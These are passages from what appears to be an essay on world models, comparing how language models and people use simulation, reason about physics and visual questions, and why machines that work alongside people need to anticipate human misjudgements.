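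A language model can also use a simulator as a separate tool. In *PhysMent* (2026), models could run a physics simulator before answering. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy rose from 29.5 to 66.7 per cent as it was allowed more rounds with the simulator. Not every model gained as much, and GPT-5.5 did best with only five rounds. DeepSeek R1 reached 48.5 per cent while relying more on prior knowledge than on the simulator. This combination of prior knowledge and simulation is close to the hybrid theories of human reasoning.

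Another objection is that human simulation is too shallow and error-prone to be a good template, but engineers can copy the method without its limits. People seem to look only one step ahead in unfamiliar games, and may be able to imagine only one object moving at a time. They also seem to run only a few simulations before they answer, whereas RoboJEPA runs its model thousands of times to make a plan. The four arguments for a world model require only that its transition function be useful, not that it share these human limits.

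People and machines also find different things difficult. In Kelly and colleagues' data, people did worst on the mathematical questions and best on the visual ones, while models did best on the mathematical questions and worst on the visual ones. But people don't always judge pictures better than models do. In *HumanVQA* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash missed 28 items that people got right, but every model tested correctly answered between 32 and 71 items that people missed. A machine built to resemble people could therefore lose some of its own strengths.

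Resemblance to human world models is more useful when a machine has to work with people. Gizdov and colleagues note that people act on a rough understanding of physics, so a machine built to assume that they see exact shapes and paths may mispredict what they will do. A robot catching a ball should use the most accurate physics it can. If it shares the task with someone who wrongly expects the ball to curve, it should also allow for the possibility that this person may reach for the wrong place.
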